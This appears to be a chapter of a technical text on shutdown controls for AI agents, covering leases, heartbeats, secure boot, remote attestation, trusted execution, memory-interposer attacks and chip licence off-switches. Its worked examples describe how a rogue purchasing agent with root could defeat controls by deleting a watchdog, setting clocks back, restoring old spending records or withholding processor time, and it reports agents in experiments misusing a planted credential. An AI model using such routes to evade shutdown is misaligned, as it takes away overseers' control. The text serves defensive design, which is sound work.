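| Opponent | An agent with ordinary rights | An agent or intruder with root on the agent's server and no access to the second machine |
| Where the stop takes effect | The server's kernel, when a user-space program requests it | The gateway, which can stop payments but nothing else |
| Who can change or cancel it | Any administrator of the server | The second machine's administrators |
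| If the control is missing | The agent keeps running and spending | If the gateway is down, no payments; if only the stop order is lost, payments continue up to $100 a day |
| What the testers tried | 20 drills in which an agent with ordinary rights overspent; a failure was an agent still running ten seconds later | 20 drills and a week of outside attacks from the agent's server; a failure was any payment after the gateway received a stop order |

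The claim for the watchdog is modest, but that protection may be enough for a company worried only about accidental overspending. The claim for the gateway is stronger, but it doesn't cover an intruder who has the second machine's password, because nobody tested that case.

A claim also needs a date and a version number. MacRae warns that a software update could change how long a VPN takes to start and expose a user whose earlier tests had found no leak. The watchdog could fail in the same way if an update made the server start the agent before the watchdog.

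## Systems that stop when permission is not renewed

Even when the payment gateway runs on its own machine, an intruder on the company's network can keep it paying by blocking the finance manager's stop order. The company can fix this by making the gateway refuse all payments unless an outside party has given it permission within the last few minutes. The finance manager then stops the spending by withholding the next permission. An intruder who blocks the network also stops the payments, because the next permission can't reach the gateway.

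Requiring a system to stop unless its permission is renewed probably helps more against an administrator than any other change to a shutdown control's design, because the system can stop without receiving a command that the administrator could block.

A permission that expires unless it is renewed is called a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep their own copies of files from a shared server. While a computer held a lease on a file, for perhaps ten seconds, the server let nobody change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashed or lost its connection, the server could wait for the lease to run out and then allow the change without contacting it.

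A heartbeat is a short message that one system sends to another at regular intervals to show that it is still running. In a shutdown control, a heartbeat shows that the sender still authorises the receiver to continue. A system that stops when its leases or heartbeats stop arriving is called fail-closed.

### Timers for faults and timers for opponents

Many machines already contain something similar, a watchdog timer. Unlike the watchdog program that guards the purchasing agent, this is a simple hardware counter that counts down and restarts the processor at zero. Working software reloads the counter before then, but frozen software cannot. In *The Grenade Timer*, Stajano and Anderson (2000) explain that engineers developed the watchdog timer for industrial controllers, where electrical noise could corrupt the memory and lock up an unattended machine.

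A watchdog timer doesn't protect against a hostile program, which can reload the counter as easily as a healthy one. Stajano and Anderson therefore proposed a "grenade timer" that not even the operating system can postpone once it is running. This puts a hard limit on how long a visiting program can hold the processor, but it doesn't suit a service that should run for months, because the timer would keep interrupting it.

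In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, Xu, Huber and colleagues designed a timer that resets a device unless software postpones it with a ticket signed by a remote server. They wanted to recover devices such as traffic lights and lift controllers after an attacker had gained root on all of them. After a reset, protected start-up code runs only software that the server has approved, which prevents the attacker's program from starting again.

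One version of the timer is a separate chip that costs less than $3. The main computer can only start the timer, request a random number from it and send it a ticket, so an attacker with root access has very little to attack. The design assumes that the attacker has no physical access and that the server is secure.

### A signed lease, step by step

Suppose the company sets up an issuer, a small server with its own accounts and administrators. The issuer holds a private key that never leaves it. The gateway holds the matching public key, which lets it check the issuer's signatures but not produce them. The finance manager's button now tells the issuer to stop signing.

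1. Every two minutes, the gateway generates a new random number, records the time and sends the number to the issuer as a challenge.
2. The issuer checks whether the finance manager has pressed stop. If not, it signs a message containing the random number, the agent's identity and a term of ten minutes.
3. The gateway checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the random number matches its latest challenge.
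4. If both checks succeed, the gateway moves the lease's expiry to ten minutes after the time at which it sent the challenge.
5. If the expiry time passes without a renewal, the gateway refuses all payments.

The random number prevents an intruder from recording Monday's permission and using it again on Tuesday. Counting from the challenge prevents the intruder from gaining time by holding back a signed permission and delivering it just before the old one expires. Gray and Cheriton's design similarly shortens the holder's lease by the time the message took to arrive and an allowance for clock error. An intruder on the network can delay or delete these messages, but that never gives the gateway more time.

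The gateway has to check the lease before every payment. A program that checks only when it starts could run for months on one ten-minute lease. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) makes this a formal rule for AI agents by requiring a currently valid lease for every protected action. It also requires a single lease to cover the whole action, because two narrow leases could together allow something that neither was meant to permit.

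### Fast stopping against availability

After the finance manager presses stop, the gateway can keep paying for up to ten minutes if it has just renewed its lease, or eight if it was about to renew.

The same figures apply if the issuer breaks down, because when no message arrives, the gateway cannot distinguish a refusal from a crash or a lost connection. The gateway can tolerate an outage of at least eight minutes, and up to ten depending on the timing, as long as it keeps retrying. With a lease of length L renewed at intervals of R, the system stops between L − R and L after the last moment the issuer would have signed.

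A shorter lease therefore stops the agent sooner but makes the system less tolerant of faults. Suppose that in one year the issuer has ten five-minute outages and one three-hour outage, and that the gateway resumes as soon as the issuer returns.

| Lease | Renewed every | Longest run after withdrawal | Outage it always survives | Unwanted stops in the year | Total time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
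| 1 minute | 12 seconds | 1 minute | 48 seconds | 11 | About 3 h 40 min |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 1 | About 2 h 50 min |
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 1 hour | 48 minutes | 1 | 2 h to 2 h 12 min |
| 1 day | 4 h 48 min | 1 day | 19 h 12 min | 0 | None |

Shortening the lease from ten minutes to one cuts the worst case by nine minutes and causes ten more stops a year. The change is hardly worth it for an agent that can spend only $100 a day, but ten minutes is a long time for an agent that can delete a company's files. In a test reported in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), five AI agents made 175 tool calls (requests to read files, run commands and so on) in 44.7 seconds. At that rate they would make about 2,300 in ten minutes.

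Lost messages cause the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Deochake simulated 100 agents that needed a fresh heartbeat every 10 seconds, on a network that lost one message in ten. The system refused 1.11 per cent of legitimate requests when heartbeats expired after 10 seconds, and 0.15 per cent when they expired after 30 seconds. Giving agents a stock of heartbeats in advance reduced the figure to 0.01 per cent, but an agent can then keep working until its stock expires.

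An issuer can soften the trade-off by sending a signed stop order as well as withholding renewals, as Deochake's protocol allows. The order takes effect quickly when the network is working, and the lease limits the delay when it isn't. An operator can also set shorter leases for more dangerous powers. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose 60-minute leases for reading and 20-minute leases for writing. A design published by the Cloud Security Alliance gives an agent's credentials a default life of five minutes and limits how often the agent can renew them, so it can't extend one task forever.

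Somebody also has to decide whether to renew the lease. If the issuer signs renewals automatically until a person objects, the lease will not stop misbehaviour that nobody notices. If a person must approve each renewal, a ten-minute lease renewed every two minutes would require 720 approvals a day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking people too often tires them and leads them to grant broad permissions that the system saves.

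### When the issuer fails

Issuer failures have stopped systems that nobody wanted to stop. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a case from October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A management system there holds a lease on each physical server and checks in with the server every few minutes. These checks depended on a database called DynamoDB. After DynamoDB became unreachable late on October 19, the leases began to expire.

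The database recovered after about two and a half hours, but so many servers then needed new leases that their attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and took another three hours to restore all the leases, partly by limiting incoming work. An issuer therefore needs enough capacity to renew many leases at once, or an outage can last much longer than the fault that caused it.

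Customers' virtual machines that were already running kept running, because a server needed a lease to be changed but not to keep running. If AWS had also used these leases as shutdown controls, many of those machines would have stopped.

Expiring credentials did more damage to Redshift, an AWS service for analysing large datasets. When some of its machines could not refresh their credentials, automated software tried to replace them, but AWS could not launch new machines then. Engineers restored the last of the affected clusters more than a day after the database had recovered. The AWS service that issues temporary credentials also had two 88-minute periods of errors. If the errors had blocked every renewal, even a one-hour lease would have expired both times.

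Running copies of an issuer in several places doesn't help if the copies share a fault. On June 12, 2025, Google's system for authorising requests to its cloud services crashed after someone inserted a policy with blank fields. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the policy and the crashes spread worldwide within seconds. Cyber Security News' *Google Massive Cloud Outage Linked to API Management System* reports that dozens of services were down for up to seven hours.

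Microsoft has chosen availability over strict expiry for Entra, which many companies use for logins. If a session expires during an Entra outage, a backup service can extend it by issuing a new access token (a temporary credential). According to Virtualization Review (2026), existing sessions from the previous three days should keep working, but changes to group membership won't take effect during the outage. An operator who tried to stop an agent by removing its account from a group would therefore have to wait for the outage to end or stop the agent another way.

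This is a sensible default for office workers, but it matters to anyone who relies on expiry as a shutdown control. According to Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service*, administrators can turn off some of these extensions. An outage may then block legitimate users.

When a lease is missing, running in a limited mode is sometimes safer than stopping completely. Xu and colleagues suggest that a lift controller that can't reach its server could start a protected "safe mode", which runs the lift but keeps the network connection off. They assume that an attacker can't block the network forever, and cite a 2015 finding that fewer than one per cent of such attacks lasted more than 24 hours. A timer of about a day would outlast nearly all of them, but it would also let a compromised device keep running for up to a day.

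### What an administrator can still change

The gateway checks its lease on a machine that the intruder cannot enter. If the company put the checking program on the agent's own server, someone with root access there could defeat it by changing the clock, editing the code or restoring a saved copy.

Root can repeatedly set the server's clock back so that the lease never seems to expire. Gray and Cheriton noted that even an accidentally slow clock can cause a computer to keep using a lease that has expired on the server. In a system designed to cut agents off within 40 seconds, Deochake found that agents kept their access for 70 seconds when the checking machine's clock was 30 seconds behind.

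Someone with root access can also remove the check from the program, or replace the issuer's public key with their own and sign new leases. Those leases would pass the signature check even though the issuer never approved them. Special hardware can make the checking code harder to alter.

The random challenge prevents someone from reusing a recorded permission, but it does not always prevent them from restoring a saved copy of the whole machine. Someone who controls the hypervisor could save a virtual machine just after a renewal and restore it later, along with the old challenge, the matching permission and the old clock reading. A checker inside that virtual machine might have no way to detect this.

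A lease that survives all three still has to withhold something the system needs. If the issuer only sends a message that means "you may continue", an administrator who ignores the message loses nothing. The alternatives differ in how much an administrator can keep:

| What the outsider withholds | What root on the agent's server can keep | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| A message that a local program checks for | Everything | Nothing, once root removes the check |
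| A key that decrypts data on the server | The key and the data, if root copied either while the lease was valid | Access to anything root hasn't already decrypted |
| Credentials that other computers check | Information already obtained with them | New requests to those computers |
| A service that runs elsewhere, such as an AI model | Past answers | Any work that needs a new answer |

The decryption key is weaker than it looks because the server has to hold it in memory to use it, and root can read that memory. Parkinson and colleagues point out a similar problem with credentials, because whatever an agent has read stays in its memory after it loses permission to read it. A remote service is the strongest of the four because the administrator never receives the component that performs the function.

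### Revoking an agent's credentials

In Deochake's test, an "orchestrator" directed the five worker agents, and Deochake terminated it to see how long they would continue. The agents made their 175 tool calls afterward, using ordinary credentials that expired after one hour, and could have continued for nearly the whole hour.

In Deochake's alternative, a worker's credentials are valid only with a recent heartbeat signed by its orchestrator. The service that receives a request sends the worker a random challenge to sign, then checks both signatures and the heartbeat's age without contacting any other system. After the orchestrator stopped running, the workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, Deochake told a worker to ignore all authentication errors and carry on. Its next ten calls all failed because the receiving service does the checking, whether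 or not the worker cooperates.

Anyone who steals the orchestrator's signing key can produce valid heartbeats for as long as services accept that key. Deochake's design therefore keeps the key in protected hardware, and Deochake does not claim that it can stop a thief who has extracted the key.

Revoking an agent's credential can also leave its earlier work in progress. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task, revokes its credential and sees its process exit. A message the agent had already placed in another company's queue can still turn a reservation into a completed transaction. The purchasing agent might similarly have placed an order with a supplier for delivery every Friday.

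Zhu and Wang tested whether an action scheduled before the stop would still take effect. It did in all three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew its authority at the source. It failed in both runs where the receiving service also began refusing work under the old authority. An operator therefore has to withdraw permission at the place where each action takes effect, which requires a list of those places.

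### A remote model and a local model

Suppose two AI purchasing agents have root access to the servers that run them. The first uses a model hosted on a supplier's computers and has credentials that expire after five minutes. The second runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, entirely on its own server.

If the supplier cuts off the first agent, the agent gets no new decisions from the model. If the company also stops renewing the agent's credentials, the payment gateway and the company's email system will start refusing its requests within five minutes, whatever rights it has on its own server. Ordinary programs that the agent left running on the server may still delete local files or do anything else that needs neither the model nor the credentials. If the agent can switch to a downloaded backup model, it becomes much like the second agent.

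Revoking the second agent's credentials blocks the same payments and emails, but the model keeps running. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a similar experiment. Researchers ran AI agents' models on their own machine and had the agents attack a gateway on a cloud server, where a false credential had been planted as bait. Three agents used it, and the gateway immediately revoked their access. It denied all 58 of their later requests, including some made minutes later, while other agents kept their access. The three agents could still send requests because revocation did not affect their models.

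The experiment is good evidence that revocation can block one agent at one gateway without affecting the others. It is weaker evidence that revocation prevents theft, because all 90 of the agents' attempts to export data went to an address that didn't exist. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the false credential instead and lost its access.

How much a local model can do without credentials depends on its task. A purchasing agent that can't pay for anything is mostly harmless. But a model that is searching stolen files or writing malicious software may already have everything it needs, and it could look for new credentials or for computers that don't require any. Encrypting the model and leasing the key to its owner would help only until the owner copied the decrypted version. To stop the computation itself, an outsider would have to withhold something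 the server can't run without, such as electricity or a licence that the chip checks.

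## Secure boot, remote attestation and protected execution

On an ordinary server, a leased decryption key is a weak shutdown control because root can copy the key from memory or delete the code that checks the lease. Processor makers sell hardware that addresses both problems. It can block altered software from starting, prove to a remote computer what software the machine has loaded, and hide a program's memory from the machine's administrator.

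The hardware cannot make a machine run a program that the administrator wants to keep switched off, so it helps a shutdown program a lot in some arrangements and very little in others.

### Secure boot

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks that begins when the machine powers on. The motherboard usually stores certificates, which many manufacturers preload for operating-system makers such as Microsoft and Red Hat (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

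1. The firmware reads the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, and checks its signature against the certificates. If the signature is missing or invalid, start-up halts.
2. The bootloader loads the kernel, which has to pass the same kind of check.
3. The kernel closes off access to the firmware and checks the signature of each driver. A driver that fails may halt the start-up or simply stay off.

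Each stage checks the next, so the whole chain depends on the first stage, called the root of trust. Nothing checks that stage, so designers put it where software cannot change it. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which run many large AI models, have their own similar chain that starts from a key fused into the chip.

If the purchasing agent has root on its server, saves an altered kernel to the disk and restarts the machine, the kernel fails the secure boot check and the server does not start. Secure boot would probably also have kept the Xerox programs Robin Hood and Friar Tuck from surviving a restart.

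But the checks usually end with the kernel and its drivers. The watchdog, its $100 limit and the list of programs to start are stored in ordinary unsigned files. The agent can remove the watchdog from the list and restart, and every check will still pass. An old bootloader with a known flaw also passes until someone revokes its signature, much like the flawed drivers that ransomware gangs use. A person at the machine can usually turn off secure boot in the firmware settings or add their own certificate.

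### Measured boot

A remote computer cannot directly check whether secure boot was on. Measured boot creates a record that the remote computer can check, usually in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Before each stage of start-up runs the next, it computes a hash of the next stage's code and sends the hash to the chip. A hash is a short number that changes if any part of the code changes.

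The chip keeps the record in registers that no software can set directly. Software can only submit a measurement m, and the chip then combines it with the register's current value R:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

The register resets to zero at each restart. After the firmware measures the bootloader (m₁) and the bootloader measures the kernel (m₂), the register holds H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Changing the kernel or the order of the two measurements changes the result.

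An altered kernel can submit false measurements of whatever it loads next, but the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's own hash. To hide that entry, the kernel would have to find a measurement that brings the register to the expected value, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function.

Measured boot records the software that loads but does not block it. An altered kernel still runs normally, and the record matters only if somebody bases a decision on it.

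### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, another computer makes that decision. Suppose the company wants to send its bank credentials only to a server that has loaded the approved payment gateway. It keeps the credentials on a key server that has separate administrators.

1. The key server sends a new random number.
2. The gateway creates a pair of keys. The security chip signs a report that contains the random number, the gateway's public key and the register values.
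3. The key server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, which shows that a genuine chip produced it.
4. The key server compares the register values with a list of approved ones.
5. If they match, it encrypts the bank credentials with the gateway's public key and sends them.

The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report. The public key should ensure that only the machine described in the report can read the credentials, but designers have found this link hard to secure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects web traffic. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection. The protocol verifies a server's software but not its location,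 and in all seven cases an attacker could make a client check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a malicious one.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | Who can rely on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Each stage it checked had an accepted signature | Users of that machine | Unsigned files, such as the watchdog's settings |
| Measured boot | Which code each stage loaded, and in what order | Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the record | The wrong code can still run |
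| Remote attestation | A genuine chip holds that record | A distant computer | Whether the code is safe, and what has happened since it loaded |

### Loaded software and running software

Suppose the gateway's server starts at 9:00, passes attestation and receives the bank credentials. At 11:00, an intruder uses a kernel flaw to become root and changes the kernel's memory without loading a new kernel. If the key server requests a new report at 11:05, the chip therefore signs the same register values as before, and the report is accurate even though the machine is no longer safe.

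Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP* that "the measurement itself is identity, not behavior." If the approved software contains a backdoor, attestation will still correctly confirm that the machine has loaded that software. Somebody has to examine the software before adding its measurement to the approved list.

An operator can narrow the gap between what attestation reports and what the machine is running. Linux can measure programs and settings files as it opens them, although the list of approved values then gets long and changes with every update. A nightly restart removes malicious code that exists only in memory, and if an intruder has altered a measured file, the machine will fail the next attestation. Kernel lockdown blocks the main ways for root to change a running kernel, which makes an attestation report more likely to still be true hours later.

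For an AI model, verifying identity is an especially poor guide to behavior. A hash of the model's parameters can confirm that it is exactly the model that testers examined, but cannot show what it will do with its next request.

### Hiding memory from the administrator

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that shields a program's memory from the machine's administrator. Intel's SGX shields part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to GPUs attached to the virtual machine.

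Designers of protected execution systems treat the host's administrator as an opponent. AMD (2020) assumes that the hypervisor, the BIOS, the device drivers and the other virtual machines are all malicious and may be working together. Microsoft, by contrast, treats Windows administrators as part of the trusted computing base.

SEV-SNP relies on the Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the CPU chip, which creates a random key for each protected virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The memory controller uses this key to encrypt whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory, so a hypervisor that reads that memory gets only encrypted data.

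Encryption alone would not prevent the hypervisor from overwriting a page of memory or restoring an old copy. The processor therefore checks every write against a table that records who owns each page. When a protected virtual machine reads its private memory, AMD intends it to receive either the last value it wrote or an error.

The Secure Processor also measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs its attestation reports, so a customer can check the virtual machine without trusting the host that started it.

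The customer still has to trust the chip maker. Asad and colleagues say that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one." Anderson's requirement that a protection be small enough to verify is also hard to meet. TDX, for example, depends on a software module that grew by 34,862 lines between versions 1.0 and 1.5. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report one flaw that let the host fully compromise a protected virtual machine and four that leaked the module's memory. Intel has fixed all five.

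Outsiders know less about Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructed the design from incomplete public information and experiments, because only one component is open source.

### Secrecy and integrity without availability

These environments protect secrecy (nobody else can read the program's memory) and integrity (nobody else can change it unnoticed), but not availability (the program gets to run). AMD's design guarantees that the hypervisor can end a protected virtual machine at any time without its cooperation, and a malicious hypervisor can keep it from ever running.

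Intel likewise states that TDX does not aim to protect a virtual machine against denial of service by the host. Reshetova and Bilbao note in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host can withhold processor time, memory and network capacity at any time. Nvidia also does not aim to protect against a hypervisor that disconnects a GPU's power.

This choice is reasonable for cloud companies, which must be able to take their computers back from any customer. Asad and colleagues add that availability cannot be enforced against an opponent "who controls the power switch."

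It also helps anyone who wants to stop an agent running inside a protected virtual machine, because the host can still switch the agent off. However, the host's monitoring software cannot read the agent's memory, so the operator may not realise that the agent needs stopping.

### A protected watchdog and a protected gateway

Suppose the purchasing agent has become root on the host and controls the hypervisor. The company has put its shutdown program in a protected virtual machine on the same server. The program could be the watchdog, which sends the host's kernel a command to kill the agent if spending passes $100. Or it could be the payment gateway, which holds the server's only copy of the bank credentials and makes the payments itself.

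| What the agent does | Protected watchdog | Protected gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to read or change the program's memory | Fails | Fails |
| Gives the program no processor time | Spending continues | Payments stop |
| Ends the program's virtual machine | Spending continues | Payments stop until the key server releases the credentials again |
| Supplies false information | The watchdog sees a total of $60 while spending climbs | The gateway still counts every order it pays |
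| Discards the program's messages | The order to kill the agent has no effect | The bank receives no payment requests |

The hardware prevents the agent from altering the watchdog, but the agent can still stop it, deny it computing resources, send it false signals or restart whatever it kills. The gateway is a much more effective control on the same hardware because the agent cannot spend anything without the gateway. If the agent denies the gateway computing resources, spending stops, just as it would if the finance manager had pressed stop.

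Restarting the gateway does not help the agent either. The key that encrypts the virtual machine's memory is lost when the virtual machine stops, so a new gateway has to pass attestation before it receives the credentials, and the finance manager can tell the key server to withhold them.

The gateway may still depend on the host for the time and disk storage. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that a host can supply a false time, and a slow clock would make a ten-minute lease last longer. Some processors give protected virtual machines a counter that the host cannot alter. Without one, the gateway can request a newly signed permission before each payment, which requires no clock.

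If the gateway saves the day's spending total on disk, the agent can restart the gateway with an older copy of the file. Encryption does not prevent this because the old copy is genuine. With a daily limit of $100, the agent could spend up to $1,100 in a day by restoring the morning's copy ten times. The company can avoid this by keeping the total on the key server. That server would also receive a request for the bank credentials at each restart, and ten extra requests in a day would be suspicious.

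A second computer with its own accounts would protect the gateway at least as well as protected execution. Protected execution is more useful for software that has to run on an untrusted machine, such as an AI model on a customer's hardware. The supplier can encrypt the model and release the key only to a protected virtual machine whose measured software checks a lease before each answer. If the customer removes the check, the measurement changes and the supplier withholds the key. Because the software that runs the model also does the check, the customer can't prevent a shutdown by denying processor time to a separate shutdown program.

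The agent's commands should run outside the protected virtual machine. If the agent can run programs inside it and becomes root there, it can remove the lease check from memory, because the hardware does not protect a virtual machine from its own administrator. The arrangement also does not restrict the use of a model that anyone can download unencrypted.

### Physical attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires someone to fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory and its motherboard. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the kernel and takes about three minutes.

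KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work on Battering RAM, says the attack's board costs under 50 euros. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts WireTap's cost at less than $1,000, and The Hacker News (2025) gives a similar figure for TEE.fail. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts, not counting labour.

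| Attack | Server memory | Cost of equipment | Protections that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4, an older type | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity in SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy and attestation in SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5, the current type | Under $1,000 | Secrecy in TDX and SEV-SNP; in some cases attestation, including Nvidia's |
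| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Integrity in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; secrecy and attestation in TDX |

The failure of attestation is the most serious one for a shutdown control. The TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines, and anyone with such a key can sign a false report of what software a machine is running. They showed that an attacker could use the keys to run AI workloads without any of the protection that Nvidia's attestation is supposed to confirm. A model supplier deceived in this way would send its decryption key to a machine with no lease check. The customer could then copy the model, and no later security update would recover it.

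According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Battering RAM and TEE.fail both work because the processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time, until the key changes. Fixing this requires new hardware.

The chip makers replied that they had not promised to prevent physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and advised anyone relying on a machine to find out how well its owner guards it.

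The replies match what the companies had published earlier. AMD's 2020 paper had excluded attacks on the memory of a running machine as "very complex", needing "a significant level of local access and resources". The attacks still need local access, but they no longer need significant resources, since the equipment costs less than €50. Nvidia's white paper of August 2025 was more ambitious. Its goals include preventing interposers on memory connections from leaking data or code, although it excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

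### Results and fixes in 2026

DDRop instead exploits a gap in memory encryption, which hides data but does not show the processor whether that data is up to date. An attacker can therefore make the processor keep using old data. Intel offers a stronger memory mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine with that mode on. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

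Two other attacks, Mior and Skyfall, matter more for AI agents because they need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack that interferes with SEV-SNP as it starts up, leaving some of its memory protections switched off. The host can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior read and wrote a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor the researchers tested. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card. Skyfall lets a hypervisor read some protected data.

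AMD's threat model covers a hostile hypervisor and BIOS, so AMD took responsibility for fixing these flaws. It issued the first updates in August 2026 and planned to give server makers the rest in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers then have to install the updates their server maker provides.

A key server can refuse machines with outdated firmware, because attestation reports include version numbers. That defence fails if the attacker can forge the report. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret an older AMD server chip, Milan, uses to derive its attestation keys.

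AMD has also fixed some problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access. Current AMD firmware checks at start-up for one kind of memory tampering that researchers had demonstrated.

### Which opponents the hardware stops

The hardware adds little against a program with ordinary rights, since the kernel already protects a separate shutdown program from it.

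A program that becomes administrator of the host faces a much harder task if the protected virtual machine contains something it needs. It cannot attach a circuit board to a server, although it might persuade or pay someone who can. A software attack like Mior is a more direct risk, and a server that runs AI models probably already has a suitable graphics card. But the program would also need control of the BIOS, which root access on the host does not always provide.

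A human intruder working over the network is in much the same position, but one who can physically reach the machine has more options. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a rogue technician could install an interposer, or that someone could plant one while the server was in transit. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist such attacks better. A key server can therefore rely partly on physical security by accepting only machines in such centres, since Intel says that data-centre operators can identify which certificates belong to their machines.

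The hardware does not stop a determined owner, who has unlimited time alone with the machine and needs to extract the model only once. It may still stop an owner without the skill or motive to attack a memory module. A supplier that needs more certainty can release the model's key only to computers in a data centre that the customer does not control, but the customer is then using a machine that somebody else owns.

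## Off-switches built into AI chips

If the purchasing agent runs an open-weight model on its own server, the model will keep running even after the company revokes all the agent's credentials. But large models need specialised processors, usually Nvidia's GPUs, and several researchers have proposed making these chips work only with a current licence issued from outside. Someone with root can change any program on the server but not the chip's circuits, so withholding the licence would stop the model.

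In September 2026, Axios still described this "ultimate kill switch" as a proposal. The published designs are detailed enough to check on paper, however.

### Operating licences

The idea grew out of US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers get round these controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating licence" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A security module on each chip would block the chip unless its licence and firmware were both up to date.

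Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the parts needed for an off-switch. But CNAS warned that their makers don't usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to harden them. In the meantime, exported chips could carry a firmware version of the licence. Later chips could show permanent signs of tampering, which would help if inspectors visited occasionally.

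*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme from RAND in which a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1 per cent of its performance instead of stopping completely. It compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks processor features. The slowdown would ruin a large training run, but a purchasing agent that normally answers in three seconds would still answer in five minutes, and could place many orders overnight.

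### A version in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version, which needs no new hardware. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The regulator signs it with a private key.

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
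2. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If all three are right, the chip records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance. If not, it refuses to compute.
4. The chip subtracts cycles as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second about a week.

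An agent with root can't simply remove these checks, because the chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed. It could try to install an older signed version that has no licence check. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that stores the oldest acceptable version and can only go up. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 chip, which has been on sale for several years, has both protections.

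This version needs only an update, so it could reach chips that customers already own. Petrie thought in 2024 that it might take 12 months, compared with two to four years for new hardware. But the owner has to install the update and raise the counter, and an owner who expects to lose a licence has a strong reason to refuse. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty.

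If a chip records used licences in ordinary memory, someone can restore an old copy of the record and use a licence twice. Permanent fuses on the chip are safer, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of them are free. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of use, and a regulator who stopped issuing licences might wait that long for the chip to stop. Alternatively, the chip could send a fresh random number with each request, as the company's payment gateway does.

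### Petrie's security blocks

The firmware version has one checking mechanism, and anyone who defeats it unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each one controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as sending packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address.

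1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so none of the operations work.
2. Each block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, as a challenge. The chip's owner passes it to an outside authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
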